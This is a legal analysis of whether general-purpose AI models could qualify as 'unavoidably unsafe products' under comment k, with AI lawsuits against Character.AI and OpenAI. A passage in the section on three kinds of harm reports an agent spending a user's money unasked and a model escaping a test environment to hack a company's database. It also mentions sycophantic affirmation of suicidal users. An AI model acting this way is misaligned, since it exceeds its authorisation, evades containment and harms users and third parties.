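# Should General-Purpose AI Models Be Treated as Unavoidably Unsafe Products?

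## Product defects, dangerous drugs and general-purpose models

In American law, an unavoidably unsafe product is a useful product that nobody yet knows how to make safe for its intended use, but that is worth selling anyway. Vaccines and prescription drugs are the usual examples. Under tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever caused the injury for money, the maker of such a product avoids one of the harsher forms of liability. General-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seem to fit the category because they are very useful but can also do serious harm, and developers have not found a reliable way to remove their capacity for harm. Whether they do fit depends on the wording of a short note that a law professor wrote in the early 1960s, with the rabies vaccine as the main example.

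### Carelessness, strict liability and defects

If a factory inspector passes lawnmowers without checking the blade bolts, and a loose blade cuts a buyer's foot, the buyer can sue for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. But the buyer has to prove the carelessness, and the evidence is inside somebody else's factory. Under strict liability, the buyer only has to show that the mower was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The seller pays even if everyone at the factory was careful.

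Most states took this rule from section 402A of the 1965 Restatement (Second) of Torts. A Restatement is a summary of judge-made law. The American Law Institute (2025), a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes the Restatements and says they are written mainly for courts and reflect the law as it stands or as a court might appropriately state it. The word "might" gives the drafters some room to go beyond existing law. No judge has to follow a Restatement, but *Relying on Restatements* (Balganesh, 2022) points out that courts in every American jurisdiction rely on or cite them.

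A mower that works as intended can still injure someone, so product liability law depends heavily on what counts as "defective". The products volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, published in 1998, sorts defects into three kinds. A mower has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, as when one unit in ten thousand leaves the factory with a cracked blade. It has a design defect if the design itself makes every unit dangerous and a reasonable change would have reduced the danger. For example, the blade might keep spinning after the user lets go of the handle, when a cheap brake would stop it. It has a warning defect if it tips over on steep slopes and there is no warning about this in the manual or on a label.

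These distinctions can decide cases. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an online casebook, reprints a 2007 decision in which the Texas Supreme Court threw out a $215,380 award against Ford. The rear axle of a nearly new pickup had come apart, and the jury blamed a manufacturing defect. But the trial judge never asked the jurors whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. They might have unknowingly faulted the design instead, and a design claim in Texas requires proof of a safer alternative.

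Courts use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a mower is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer with ordinary knowledge of mowers would expect. Buyers expect the blade to cut, but few expect it to keep cutting for ten seconds after they release the handle. Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh the design's dangers against its benefits. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the California jury instruction in full. The instruction lists the severity and likelihood of the harm, whether a safer design was feasible when the product was made, and that design's cost and other disadvantages. In California, once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the harm, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under the Third Restatement, the plaintiff must generally identify a reasonable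 alternative design. A mower with a blade brake would qualify, but one without a blade would not, because the alternative must still cut grass.

So despite its name, strict liability for design defects often comes close to a test of whether the maker's choices were reasonable. Ramakrishnan makes this point about the risk-utility test in particular, and it affects how much difference the special treatment of drugs makes.

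### Comment k, clause by clause

The special treatment is in comment k, one of the explanatory notes attached to section 402A. Henderson and Twerski (2015), in *Drug Design Liability*, trace it to the Institute's 1961 meeting, where some members wanted to exempt prescription drugs from strict liability altogether. They lost the vote, and a second motion, for a comment excluding drugs, also failed. William Prosser, the professor in charge of the draft, then wrote a comment that kept drugs under the rule but softened it for them. Henderson and Twerski, who later drafted the products volume of the Third Restatement, call the result an "ill-conceived jumble of ideas". Page, in *Generic Product Risks*, reviewed the same debate and found the comment's meaning ambiguous. Comment k has lasted even though the Institute regards section 402A as superseded. By January 2015, the legal database Westlaw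 listed 449 cases citing it.

The comment opens with products that are "quite incapable of being made safe" in "the present state of human knowledge". The standard is what anyone knows how to do, so it doesn't protect a maker who didn't try a known fix. Henderson and Twerski find the phrase confusing, in a way that will matter for AI. It could refer to a danger that nobody could have discovered at the time of sale, or to one that everybody knows about and nobody can remove. A lot of ordinary danger fits neither reading. A mower blade is dangerous because it cuts, and no amount of research will change that. Their own example is a car without an engine, which would be very safe but useless. If leftover danger of that sort were enough, nearly every product would be "unavoidably unsafe".

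Next, the product must be incapable of being made safe for its "intended and ordinary use". This clause is easy to apply to the rabies vaccine, Prosser's "outstanding example", because the vaccine's only use is injection into people at risk of rabies.

The rabies vaccine of Prosser's day quite often did very serious harm to the people who received it, but rabies itself always killed them, and horribly, so both selling and using the vaccine were "fully justified". The patient who ran the risk also got the benefit. Few products have a case that strong. At the other extreme, Henderson and Twerski mention the exploding novelty cigar, whose seller is liable for injuries even though the danger is inherent, because the product is worth so little.

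The last two clauses concern the maker's conduct. The product must be "properly prepared", so a contaminated batch gets no protection, and it must come with "proper directions and warning". Prosser added that many such drugs, for this reason, can legally reach patients only through a doctor.

The second half of the comment extends this to "new or experimental drugs". For these, too little time has passed for medical experience to build up, and there may be no assurance of safety "or perhaps even of purity of ingredients". The seller is still protected if the existing experience justifies the sale. Henderson and Twerski think Prosser should have left the passage out. Its remark about purity seems to excuse even manufacturing defects, which makes sense only if patients have knowingly accepted the risk. This is probably the most attractive passage in the comment for an industry that releases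 new models every few weeks. But the seller still needs some real experience with the product, and the closing line covers only a "known but apparently reasonable risk".

Put as conditions for the maker to meet, comment k comes to this:

1. Nobody, in the present state of knowledge, can make the product safe.
2. The danger arises in the product's intended and ordinary use.
3. The product's benefit justifies selling and using it despite the danger. (For a new product, limited experience may be enough to show this.)
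4. The maker has prepared the product properly.
5. The maker has supplied proper directions and warnings.

A maker who meets all five conditions escapes strict liability for the product's design. A patient paralysed by the rabies vaccine, for example, cannot win by arguing that a vaccine this dangerous must be defective. The maker can still be held strictly liable for a bad batch, and can still be sued for failure to warn and, on most readings, for negligence. In *Toner v. Lederle Laboratories* (Idaho 1987), a jury found that a vaccine had caused a child's paralysis. It rejected the strict liability claim but found the manufacturer negligent, and a federal appeals court then asked the Idaho Supreme Court how comment k affected each kind of claim. Bexis (2011), on a blog about drug and device litigation, takes a narrower view, under which a prescription product is defective only if something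 is wrong with its preparation or its warnings. Courts have split over how far the protection goes and which drugs get it.

How much comment k helps a maker also depends on the test for design defects. Where the plaintiff has to show a safer alternative, the maker of a product that truly has none would win without the comment. Henderson and Twerski likewise say that the general rule against liability for inherent dangers covers all products, not only drugs. Under the consumer expectations test, the comment helps the maker more, because without it a patient who never expected to be paralysed might recover even though no one could have made a better vaccine. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes plaintiffs pleading both tests against AI companies.

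### What a general-purpose model is

Engineers design every part of a mower, and programmers write ordinary software in much the same way, line by line. Developers instead train a general-purpose model by adjusting a huge array of numbers, called weights, which are, in Ramakrishnan's words, "discovered rather than designed". The weights are first set more or less at random. A training program then feeds in the opening of a sentence, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Further training rewards answers that human raters like, or correct solutions to mathematics and coding problems. The resulting model can converse, write programs and carry out long tasks on a computer.

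This makes the three kinds of defect hard to apply, even if a model is legally a product, which courts have not settled. Ramakrishnan thinks a model's bad tendencies are probably not manufacturing defects, because they run through the whole product line. Everyone who uses a given version gets the same weights, which suggests a design defect instead. But no engineer chose the tendency, and often there is no specific design flaw to identify. Sometimes there is, as when a developer's standing instructions tell the model to please the user. More often the complaint will be that the developer tested too little before release, which closely resembles a negligence claim.

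How a model is released also matters. Most of the strongest models are available only through an interface. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers or its cloud provider's, can watch for suspicious use, and can cut off a customer or update the model. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Ramakrishnan stresses that this is irreversible, and that a person with modest technical skill can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. So condition 1 may be met for one copy of a model and not for another, because "made safe" can include filters and monitoring while the model runs on the developer's servers, but only protections that survive tampering once someone else has downloaded it.

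The comparison with drugs is persuasive mainly because of dual-use capabilities, which serve both good and bad ends. They resemble the vaccine, where one injection carried both the protection and the danger. Finding flaws in software is the clearest case. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A company that maintains such software can use a list of its flaws to repair it, but a criminal can use the same list to break in. Both uses depend on the same ability to find flaws, so a developer who trains it out of the model also takes it from defenders.

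Catherine Sharkey, a law professor writing in Lawfare, argues for treating AI much as the United States treats drugs and medical devices, with strict official review before sale and product liability suits afterwards. Applying only comment k to AI would give developers the liability protection available to drug makers without requiring that review.

The comparison with drugs is weaker when the person harmed is not the user. The rabies patient took the vaccine and stood to gain from it, but a hospital that loses its records to an intruder who used a model may never have used the model itself, and no warning label would have reached it. Condition 2 is also hard to apply, because it's hard to identify the intended and ordinary use of something that writes code, discusses symptoms and drafts letters to landlords.

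### Three kinds of harm

How comment k applies depends heavily on how the harm occurs, and general arguments about "AI harm" tend to combine three situations that need to be treated separately.

One is bad output to an ordinary user, such as when a chatbot invents a medical fact or agrees with a suicidal person that life is hopeless. Plaintiffs in the current lawsuits blame the latter on sycophancy, a trained habit of affirming whatever the user says. This situation is the closest to the drug cases because the injured person was using the product more or less as intended, a warning could at least have reached them, and it is clear whose expectations matter under the consumer expectations test. The argument will mostly be over condition 1, and whether developers could have trained the habit out.

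Deliberate misuse against third parties is different because a human wrongdoer stands between the model and the victim. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. He argues that virtually no court would hold the developer strictly liable. If he is right, comment k would give developers little added protection in such cases, because they hardly face strict liability anyway. A negligence claim has a real chance, for instance if the developer ignored signs of an attack in progress, but on most readings comment k doesn't affect negligence claims. It is also doubtful that theft counts as "intended and ordinary use", though a victim's lawyer could reply that the model is meant for writing code.

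Finally, a model can cause harm by taking actions no one requested. An OpenAI agent spent $31 of a user's money on eggs without being instructed to buy them. In July 2026 another OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into a different company's database. The egg-buying agent was on the market, so a court could consider whether present methods can keep such an agent within its instructions. Product liability covers only products that someone sells or distributes. The escaped model was running inside OpenAI, so product liability would not apply to the break-in, with or without comment k, and the hacked company would have to sue in negligence.

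## Court decisions on which products are unavoidably unsafe

Prosser's comment leaves open whether courts should examine products one at a time or protect a whole class at once, and which side has to prove that a danger was unavoidable. Judges have decided these questions mostly in lawsuits over vaccines, hormones and birth control pills, and they disagree. Bexis, who surveyed the states in 2011 from the defence side, put about twenty jurisdictions in each camp, though some are there only because a federal judge guessed what the state's own courts would do. Idaho's rule is perhaps the most demanding for manufacturers and California's the most generous.

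### A vaccine in Idaho

In *Toner v. Lederle Laboratories*, the injured child was Kevin Toner, who received Lederle's Tri-Immunol vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough) in 1979, when he was three months old. He became permanently paralysed from the waist down. The vaccine contained whole killed pertussis bacteria because scientists did not know which of the organism's fifteen or sixteen antigens (the parts that provoke an immune response) gave the protection. They could not remove the toxic parts and be sure that the vaccine would still work. Severe reactions were expected once in every 100,000 to 310,000 doses.

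The Toners' case against Lederle relied on a vaccine from another company, Eli Lilly. Lilly had made the vaccine, Tri-Solgen, by treating the killed bacteria with salt, and the family's experts testified that whole-cell vaccines were five times more reactive than Tri-Solgen. But no study had established that Tri-Solgen caused fewer of the severe reactions. Lilly had left the vaccine business in 1975, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to relicense the product, so selling it would have been a crime. The jury still awarded $1,131,200. Justice Bistline, writing for the Idaho Supreme Court, interpreted the jury's negligence verdict as a finding that Lederle had carelessly failed to develop a safer vaccine and seek approval for it.

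Bistline then set out what a seller must prove to use comment k. The seller must show that no feasible alternative design at the time of sale would have served the product's purpose with less risk on balance. To compare designs, a court looks at how much of the risk the alternative would remove and at each design's cost, benefits and overall safety, including any new danger from the alternative. If there was no such alternative, the court weighs the product's benefits against its risks, and the scales "must clearly tip" towards the benefits. The seller has to know what experts in its field know, so it can't plead ignorance of a safer method that others had published. Each product needs its own evidence and hearing in the trial court.

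The Idaho test is more lenient toward makers of new products than it looks, because it covers dangers that nobody could have discovered as well as known ones, and the benefits only have to *appear* greater than the risks on the best information available at the time. But later sales lose this protection if new information shifts the balance or someone works out a safer design. Japan already had a different kind of pertussis vaccine, based on inactivated toxin, when the court ruled. This may be the hardest part of the test for AI developers, because a company's next release can be evidence that its current one could be safer.

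The court never decided whether Tri-Immunol qualified, because only the negligence verdict was under appeal. Bistline held that comment k is no defence to negligence, but added that the two inquiries differ little in substance, since both depend on whether the maker acted reasonably in designing and selling the product. The federal judges who had referred the case to Idaho similarly said that whether a product is unavoidably unsafe seems to depend on whether its maker properly pursued the research. If they are right, a company that neglects safety research can't later rely on the resulting ignorance.

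### All prescription drugs in California

A year later, the California Supreme Court took the opposite approach in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988). The case covered at least 69 lawsuits over DES, a hormone drug that pregnant women had taken to prevent miscarriage. Their children alleged that the drug had injured them in the womb and that its manufacturers had known it contained a cancer-causing substance. Justice Mosk wrote for a unanimous court, which held that manufacturers are not strictly liable for the design of any prescription drug.

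The court did not accept the manufacturers' argument that a drug, as a fixed compound, cannot be redesigned the way a machine can be fitted with a guard, and its ruling does not rest on that argument. Mosk wrote that he and his colleagues "seriously doubt" that a drug like DES cannot be made safer. A plaintiff might prove that removing one component would have left the drug just as effective, or that less harmful drugs could already prevent miscarriage. Bexis gives the opposite impression by ending the quotation at "We agree with defendants", shortly before the court states its doubt.

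The court actually based its decision on policy. It reasoned that a lawnmower makes work easier and perfume gives pleasure, but a drug may be needed to relieve suffering or keep someone alive, and some users will be harmed whatever the maker does. It added that fear of large judgments could keep such drugs off the market or make them too expensive for the people who need them most. Mosk cited an anti-nausea drug for pregnant women that left the market in 1983, when insurance cost almost as much as sales brought in. He also cited a vaccine whose price had risen from 11 cents to $11.40 a dose in four years, with $8 of that going into an insurance reserve.

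The defendants supplied these examples, which support the rule less strongly than they first appear to. The court noted that the price rises and withdrawals occurred even though almost every state already applied comment k's milder standard. It also declined to say whether the products had been good for public health. The examples are decent evidence that lawsuits can raise prices and drive products off the market, but they don't show how much worse these effects would have been under strict liability for design.

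Mosk also had to address *Kearl v. Lederle Laboratories*, a 1985 decision by a lower California court. Bexis counts seventeen citations to it in the Idaho opinion. Under *Kearl*, the trial judge hears evidence without the jury and decides whether the maker intended the product to confer an exceptionally important benefit, whether the risk was both substantial and unavoidable when the product went on sale, and whether the public's interest in having the product outweighs its interest in holding the maker strictly liable.

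Mosk saw some appeal in sorting drugs this way. It seemed unjust to give the makers of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, the same protection as the makers of penicillin. But he thought the sorting itself would do the damage, because a company could not know in advance which rule would apply to its drug, and two judges might disagree about the same drug. The company would also have to win much the same argument twice, before the judge and then the jury.

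Under the California rule, drug makers can still be sued over manufacturing defects, negligence and missing warnings. A footnote in *Brown* expressly keeps them subject to "general principles of negligence", though Bexis calls a later suggestion that California might allow negligent-design claims "goofy dictum". In *Carlin v. Superior Court (Upjohn Co.)* (1996), the California Supreme Court kept drug makers strictly liable for failing to warn of known or knowable dangers. It had already applied the same standard to manufacturers of all products in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), an asbestos case. So if a chatbot counts as a product in California, its developer already has one of the benefits of comment k without having to qualify for it, because manufacturers aren't strictly liable for failing to warn of unknowable dangers.

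Utah's highest court adopted the California result in *Grundberg v. Upjohn* (1991), but preferred to rely on policy rather than the wording of the comment. One of its reasons, in the opinion as Bexis quotes it, was the FDA's "elaborate regulatory system." *Brown* has a similar footnote about the agency's control over testing, manufacture and labels.

### Birth control pills in Colorado and Arkansas

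When judges examine drugs one by one, the result can depend on how broadly they describe each drug's purpose. Jo Ellen Heath was taking the birth control pill Ortho-Novum 1/50 when she reported bleeding between periods, and her doctor switched her to Ortho-Novum 1/80, which contained more estrogen. In 1974, when she was 28, her kidneys failed and she needed a transplant. Her experts blamed the pill, and a jury awarded her $975,000 plus interest.

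Justice Vollack, in *Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp. v. Heath* (1986), wrote for the majority of the Colorado Supreme Court that reversed the award and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had told the jurors to apply the consumer expectations test, which the majority thought unsuitable for a danger that only technical evidence can measure. He had also refused to tell them about comment k. Colorado's version of the defence, which the court had first set out in a 1983 case about infected blood, has four parts:

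1. The product's utility must greatly outweigh the risk that its use creates.
2. The risk must be a known one.
3. There must be no other way to achieve the product's benefits.
4. The risk must be unavoidable under the present state of knowledge.

The majority thought a jury could find all four requirements satisfied. Ortho's witnesses had testified that nothing else prevented the bleeding while protecting against pregnancy equally well. Two justices dissented. They saw the basic benefit as birth control, which women could get without taking estrogen. In their view, the higher dose added only relief from an inconvenience, while making the danger of blood clots much greater.

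The judges all had the same evidence about the pill and disagreed largely over how to describe its benefit. A judge would face the same choice with a general-purpose model. A much narrower and safer program might be an adequate alternative if the benefit is help with homework or with getting an airline refund, but only another general-purpose system counts as an alternative if the benefit is being able to attempt almost any task.

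Colorado's second condition also conflicts with the Idaho rule. Read literally, it disqualifies a product whose danger nobody foresaw, while Idaho protects the seller in that situation. Idaho's rule is therefore much better for a developer whose model does something unpredictable. *Unavoidably Unsafe (Comment k)*, a chapter in a guide for Colorado lawyers, reports that later law has overruled or superseded both *Heath* and the blood case on other grounds, so the Colorado decisions also need to be used with care.

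Sometimes the manufacturer already sells a safer alternative. In *Brochu v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1981), a woman had taken a contraceptive with twice the estrogen of another pill from the same company, and the evidence was that the weaker pill worked just as well. A federal appeals court applied strict liability. When Mosk reviewed the law seven years later, he knew of no other decision that had done so for a prescription drug.

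Another high-estrogen pill, Ovulen-28, gave rise to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *West v. Searle & Co* (1991). The court made comment k an affirmative defence, which means that the defendant has to raise it and prove it. To decide whether a feasible alternative existed, Arkansas judges compare the two designs on four points:

- the magnitude of the risk that the alternative avoids
- the costs of the two designs
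- their benefits
- their relative safety

A law firm's note on Arkansas product liability still gives this as the state's test (Bates and Jackson, 2023). The test matches Idaho's on almost every point.

The Wests lost their case even with the burden on the manufacturer. The trial court threw it out again after the first appeal, and this time the Arkansas Supreme Court agreed, in *West v. G.D. Searle & Co* (1994). Justice Robert L. Brown dissented in part. He would have let the design claim go forward because a retired Searle employee had testified that the pill's estrogen levels were high.

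In *Feldman v Lederle* (1984), a case about an antibiotic that discoloured a patient's teeth, the New Jersey Supreme Court objected to a blanket rule because some drugs are unsafe only because they were badly designed or made, and it saw no reason to treat those as unavoidably unsafe. Legislators have not always agreed. Bexis reports that New Jersey later passed a statute presuming that FDA-approved products are not defective unless the plaintiff can rebut the presumption. Ohio replaced its case-by-case approach with a statute covering all prescription drugs and devices that carry adequate warnings.

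### Section 6(c) and the reasonable doctor

Henderson and Twerski discuss these decisions under the heading "Conceptual Chaos". Section 6(c) of the Third Restatement sets a separate rule for prescription drugs and medical devices. A drug's design is defective only if its foreseeable risks are so great, compared with its foreseeable benefits, that reasonable health-care providers who knew about both would not prescribe it to any class of patients.

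A drug's design is not defective if the drug is suitable for at least one class of patients. Thalidomide would probably pass this test today, because doctors prescribe it under tight controls for a complication of leprosy and for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. If a doctor gave it to a pregnant woman for morning sickness, she could sue the doctor, or the manufacturer if its warning was poor, but a claim that the design was defective would almost certainly fail.

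Courts have also divided over section 6(c). Bexis notes that federal judges in Arizona have followed it. The Nebraska Supreme Court rejected it in *Freeman v. Hoffman-La Roche* (2000), a case about an acne drug, because it thought the rule would make it nearly impossible for patients to recover. It chose a version of comment k under which the maker must prove that the drug's benefits justified its risks and that nobody could have made it safer at the time. Henderson and Twerski themselves ask why a plaintiff would bother with a section 6(c) claim when a failure-to-warn claim costs less to bring.

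Section 6(c) makes sense only because doctors decide who gets a drug. They can give a dangerous one to the patients it suits and withhold it from everyone else. Most chatbots are open to anyone with a browser, so a model suited to security engineers is also available to criminals and children. A developer that releases a model only to vetted users could make the argument more credibly, but it would still need to show that someone competent does the vetting.

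### "Unavoidable" in the US Supreme Court

In 1986 Congress created a no-fault compensation fund for vaccine injuries and, in exchange, limited lawsuits against manufacturers. Under that limit, which borrows much of its language from Prosser, a manufacturer is not liable for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and came with proper directions and warnings. In 1992, the infant Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of receiving Lederle's diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine. The compensation program rejected her family's claim, so they sued over the vaccine's design.

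The family lost by six votes to two in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that "unavoidable" takes the vaccine's design as given. He reasoned that a manufacturer could always have avoided a side effect by selling a different vaccine without the harmful element, so the protection would never apply if plaintiffs could point to other designs. The family argued that Congress had taken the word from comment k, and that by 1986 most courts required proof that the particular product could not be made safe. Scalia replied that the comment defines its category by a "hodge-podge of criteria" and a few examples, and that courts in 1986 had no common understanding of it.

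In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor read "unavoidable" much more narrowly, applying it to a side effect only if no feasible alternative design would have eliminated it without compromising the vaccine's cost and utility. Removing the "harmful element" often means removing the killed or weakened germ that makes a vaccine work, so she thought it wrong to say that every side effect is avoidable. Scalia objected that nobody could apply her test, because it didn't specify how much more expensive or less effective an alternative could be before it "compromises" the product. Sotomayor answered that courts had been deciding such cases for years.

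She seems right that courts can make this comparison, since the Idaho and Arkansas factors are an attempt at it. But Scalia's question is a fair one, and it would be harder to answer for a chatbot than for a vaccine. A model that refuses more requests may be safer but is also less useful, and someone would have to decide how much usefulness its developer should give up.

The decision itself would give developers little help. The Court was interpreting one statute, and Scalia wrote that he had "no need to consider the finer points of comment k". State judges remain free to examine designs in cases that the statute doesn't cover. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result, also relied on features specific to vaccines: an expert agency that reviews them, and a compensation program whose specialists decide who has been injured.

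### Asbestos, pesticides and blood

Prosser thought unavoidably unsafe products were "especially common" among drugs, but he did not limit the category to them. The dissent in *Heath* lists several decisions that treated asbestos fibre and transfused blood as unavoidably unsafe, and one from Missouri that refused to treat a golf cart that way.

In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp.* (1973), a federal appeals court accepted that asbestos insulation could be considered unavoidably unsafe, but it still upheld a jury's verdict against the manufacturers. Clarence Borel had installed insulation for more than thirty years when he developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and then mesothelioma, a cancer. The court reasoned that a product can be useful enough to sell despite a danger that nobody can remove, provided that the people exposed to it are warned and can decide whether to take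 the risk. It held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert, and these manufacturers had not adequately warned insulation workers about a disease that the medical literature had linked to asbestos decades earlier.

The pesticide case *Ruiz-Guzman v. Amvac Chemical Corp.* (2000) is a better guide to how a court might treat a useful non-medical product. Farmworkers in Washington State had fallen ill after exposure to the insecticide Phosdrin. Washington protects prescription drugs as a class, but its Supreme Court declined to do the same for pesticides. The court held that a pesticide can qualify as unavoidably unsafe, but that each product must be judged individually. It also allowed the workers to offer a different pesticide as the safer alternative, so the manufacturer could not win merely by proving that Phosdrin itself had no safer form.

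If that approach spreads, a state's generous rule for drugs would be a poor guide to how its courts treat other products. An AI developer would also have to defend its model against comparisons with competitors' models, and perhaps with software that isn't a general-purpose model.

Courts on either side of the Atlantic have ruled differently on infected blood. In *Doe v. Miles Laboratories* (1991), which Bexis summarises, a federal appeals court applying Maryland law gave a blood product the protection of comment k. The court considered whether any test could have detected the virus at the time, how useful the product was, whether it had a substitute, and how large the risk of transmitting the disease was.

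An English judge, Mr Justice Burton, reached the opposite result in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). The claimants had caught hepatitis C from transfusions, many of them before the blood service had a test for the virus. English law on this point comes from a 1985 European directive, under which a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people generally are entitled to expect. Burton held that the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood, whether or not the blood service could have avoided the infection.

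The directive has a defence for defects that no one could have discovered given the state of scientific knowledge. Burton held that it did not apply, because the service knew that some bags carried the virus, even though it could not tell which ones. Under Colorado's test, by contrast, knowledge of the risk is a condition for protection. The English ruling would be a problem for a chatbot developer that knows some of its model's answers contain invented facts but cannot reliably tell which ones. But in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a hip implant, another High Court judge disagreed with parts of Burton's reasoning and thought that whether a risk was avoidable could sometimes be relevant.

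### What the defendant has to prove

Under the strict reading, as Idaho and Arkansas apply it, the defendant must prove that no feasible alternative would have served the product's purpose with less risk, and that the product's apparent benefits outweighed its dangers. Idaho requires that the benefits clearly outweigh the dangers and that the design be as safe as the best available research permits. The product must also have been properly made and carry proper warnings. For an AI developer, these requirements would presumably apply to the version of the model that injured the plaintiff, as of the date the developer supplied it, including any filters and monitoring that came with it. If the developer's proof fails, the ordinary rules on design defects apply, and the developer can still win if the plaintiff can't satisfy them.

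Under the generous reading, a drug maker has to prove almost nothing about design. It needs to show that its product is a prescription drug, and it keeps the protection if it prepared the drug properly and warned of the dangers it knew about or could have discovered. An AI developer's product is not a prescription drug, so the developer would have to persuade a court to recognise general-purpose models as a new protected class, without the FDA review or the prescribing doctor that helped to justify the rule for drugs. If the court treated models as Washington treats pesticides, the strict reading would apply, and the developer would have to prove that nobody knew how to make its model safer.

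## Lawsuits and legal scholarship on AI models as products

Comment k protects sellers of products, so an AI developer can use it only if its model is a product. Developers have so far argued that their models are not products. If a chatbot is a service, strict liability doesn't apply and the developer doesn't need comment k. The comment is therefore a fallback for developers that lose this argument, and one chatbot company lost at least part of it in May 2025.

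### The chatbot in *Garcia*

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. Character Technologies runs Character A.I., an app on which people talk to chatbots with invented personalities. Sewell began using it at 14 and died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case before either side had presented evidence. At that stage a judge must assume that everything in the complaint is true, so the ruling concerns what the law would allow if Garcia could prove her account.

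In her *Order* (2025) for the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. Florida follows section 402A, which lists a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but doesn't define the word. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products, and one court rejected a mother's claim that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. But in 2022 a Florida trial court held that the Lyft app was a product, in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver whom the app had allegedly distracted. That claim concerned how the app worked, not any idea expressed in it.

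Conway used the same distinction. Garcia complained about the app's design, saying that it did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering. She also complained about its content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Conway held that Character A.I. was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app."

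Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided in the Character.AI suit. *Judge: Product Suit Over Character.AI Proceeds* (2025), in the litigation newsletter Mealey's, reported that a chatbot "constitutes a product under Florida law" and that its outputs are not protected speech. The title of the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* is equally broad. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* notes that the ruling covers only defects in the app's design.

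The narrower reading is closer to the text. On speech, too, Conway wrote only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". But her limit may not exclude much. She added that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, so a plaintiff can bring in the content by blaming the design. Design and content are also harder to separate in a language model than in Lyft's app, because the training that gives a chatbot its manner also shapes what it says. A reply that flatters a delusional user could be an "expression" or a design feature, and Conway gave no test in the order for deciding which.

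The claim against Google matters more for general-purpose models. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the app's underlying technology and the computing infrastructure to run it. Conway accepted that, on those facts, Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component. The alleged defect was the humanlike character of the language model itself. But she said Google would not have supplied a component if the start-up had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. A developer that sells other companies access to its model to build into their apps is much closer to the component maker.

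No higher court will review the *Garcia* order. Conway refused to certify an early appeal in July 2025, according to the National Law Review, and Ramakrishnan notes that the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related cases. The order is one federal trial judge's reading of Florida law and does not bind other courts. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor who follows internet cases, warns that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope", but he also considers the opposite possibility, that plaintiffs' lawyers will extinguish the industry. Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

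### What the plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege

Most of the current cases are against OpenAI, and nearly everything in them is still an allegation. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025 after their teenage son Adam died by suicide. According to the *Artificial Intelligence* page of the legal news service MLex, they blame ChatGPT's design and lack of warnings, under both strict liability and negligence. They also sue for wrongful death and unfair competition.

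One of the Raines' allegations bears directly on whether the danger was unavoidable. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI already had technology for blocking conversations and used it when people asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The article also reports that, on the day of the suit, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content. If the Raines can prove their allegation, comment k would be of little use to OpenAI in this case, because the company would have had at least a partial fix and chosen not to use it.

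In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and described his actions as misuse. It said he had bypassed its safeguards, broken its terms of use and received more than a hundred suggestions to seek help. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post, explains that the Raines also rely on the consumer expectations test. Comment k would help a developer most under that test.

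In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve California suits, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The courts call the group the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, but that is only a title. The families were still in court on December 1, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), and no judge there appears to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product.

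Plaintiffs may be able to win without a ruling on whether AI models are products. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users, while the state's courts were still divided over whether such features are products. *The platform is the product*, a post on SCOCAblog, which covers the California Supreme Court, argues that courts should treat them as products.

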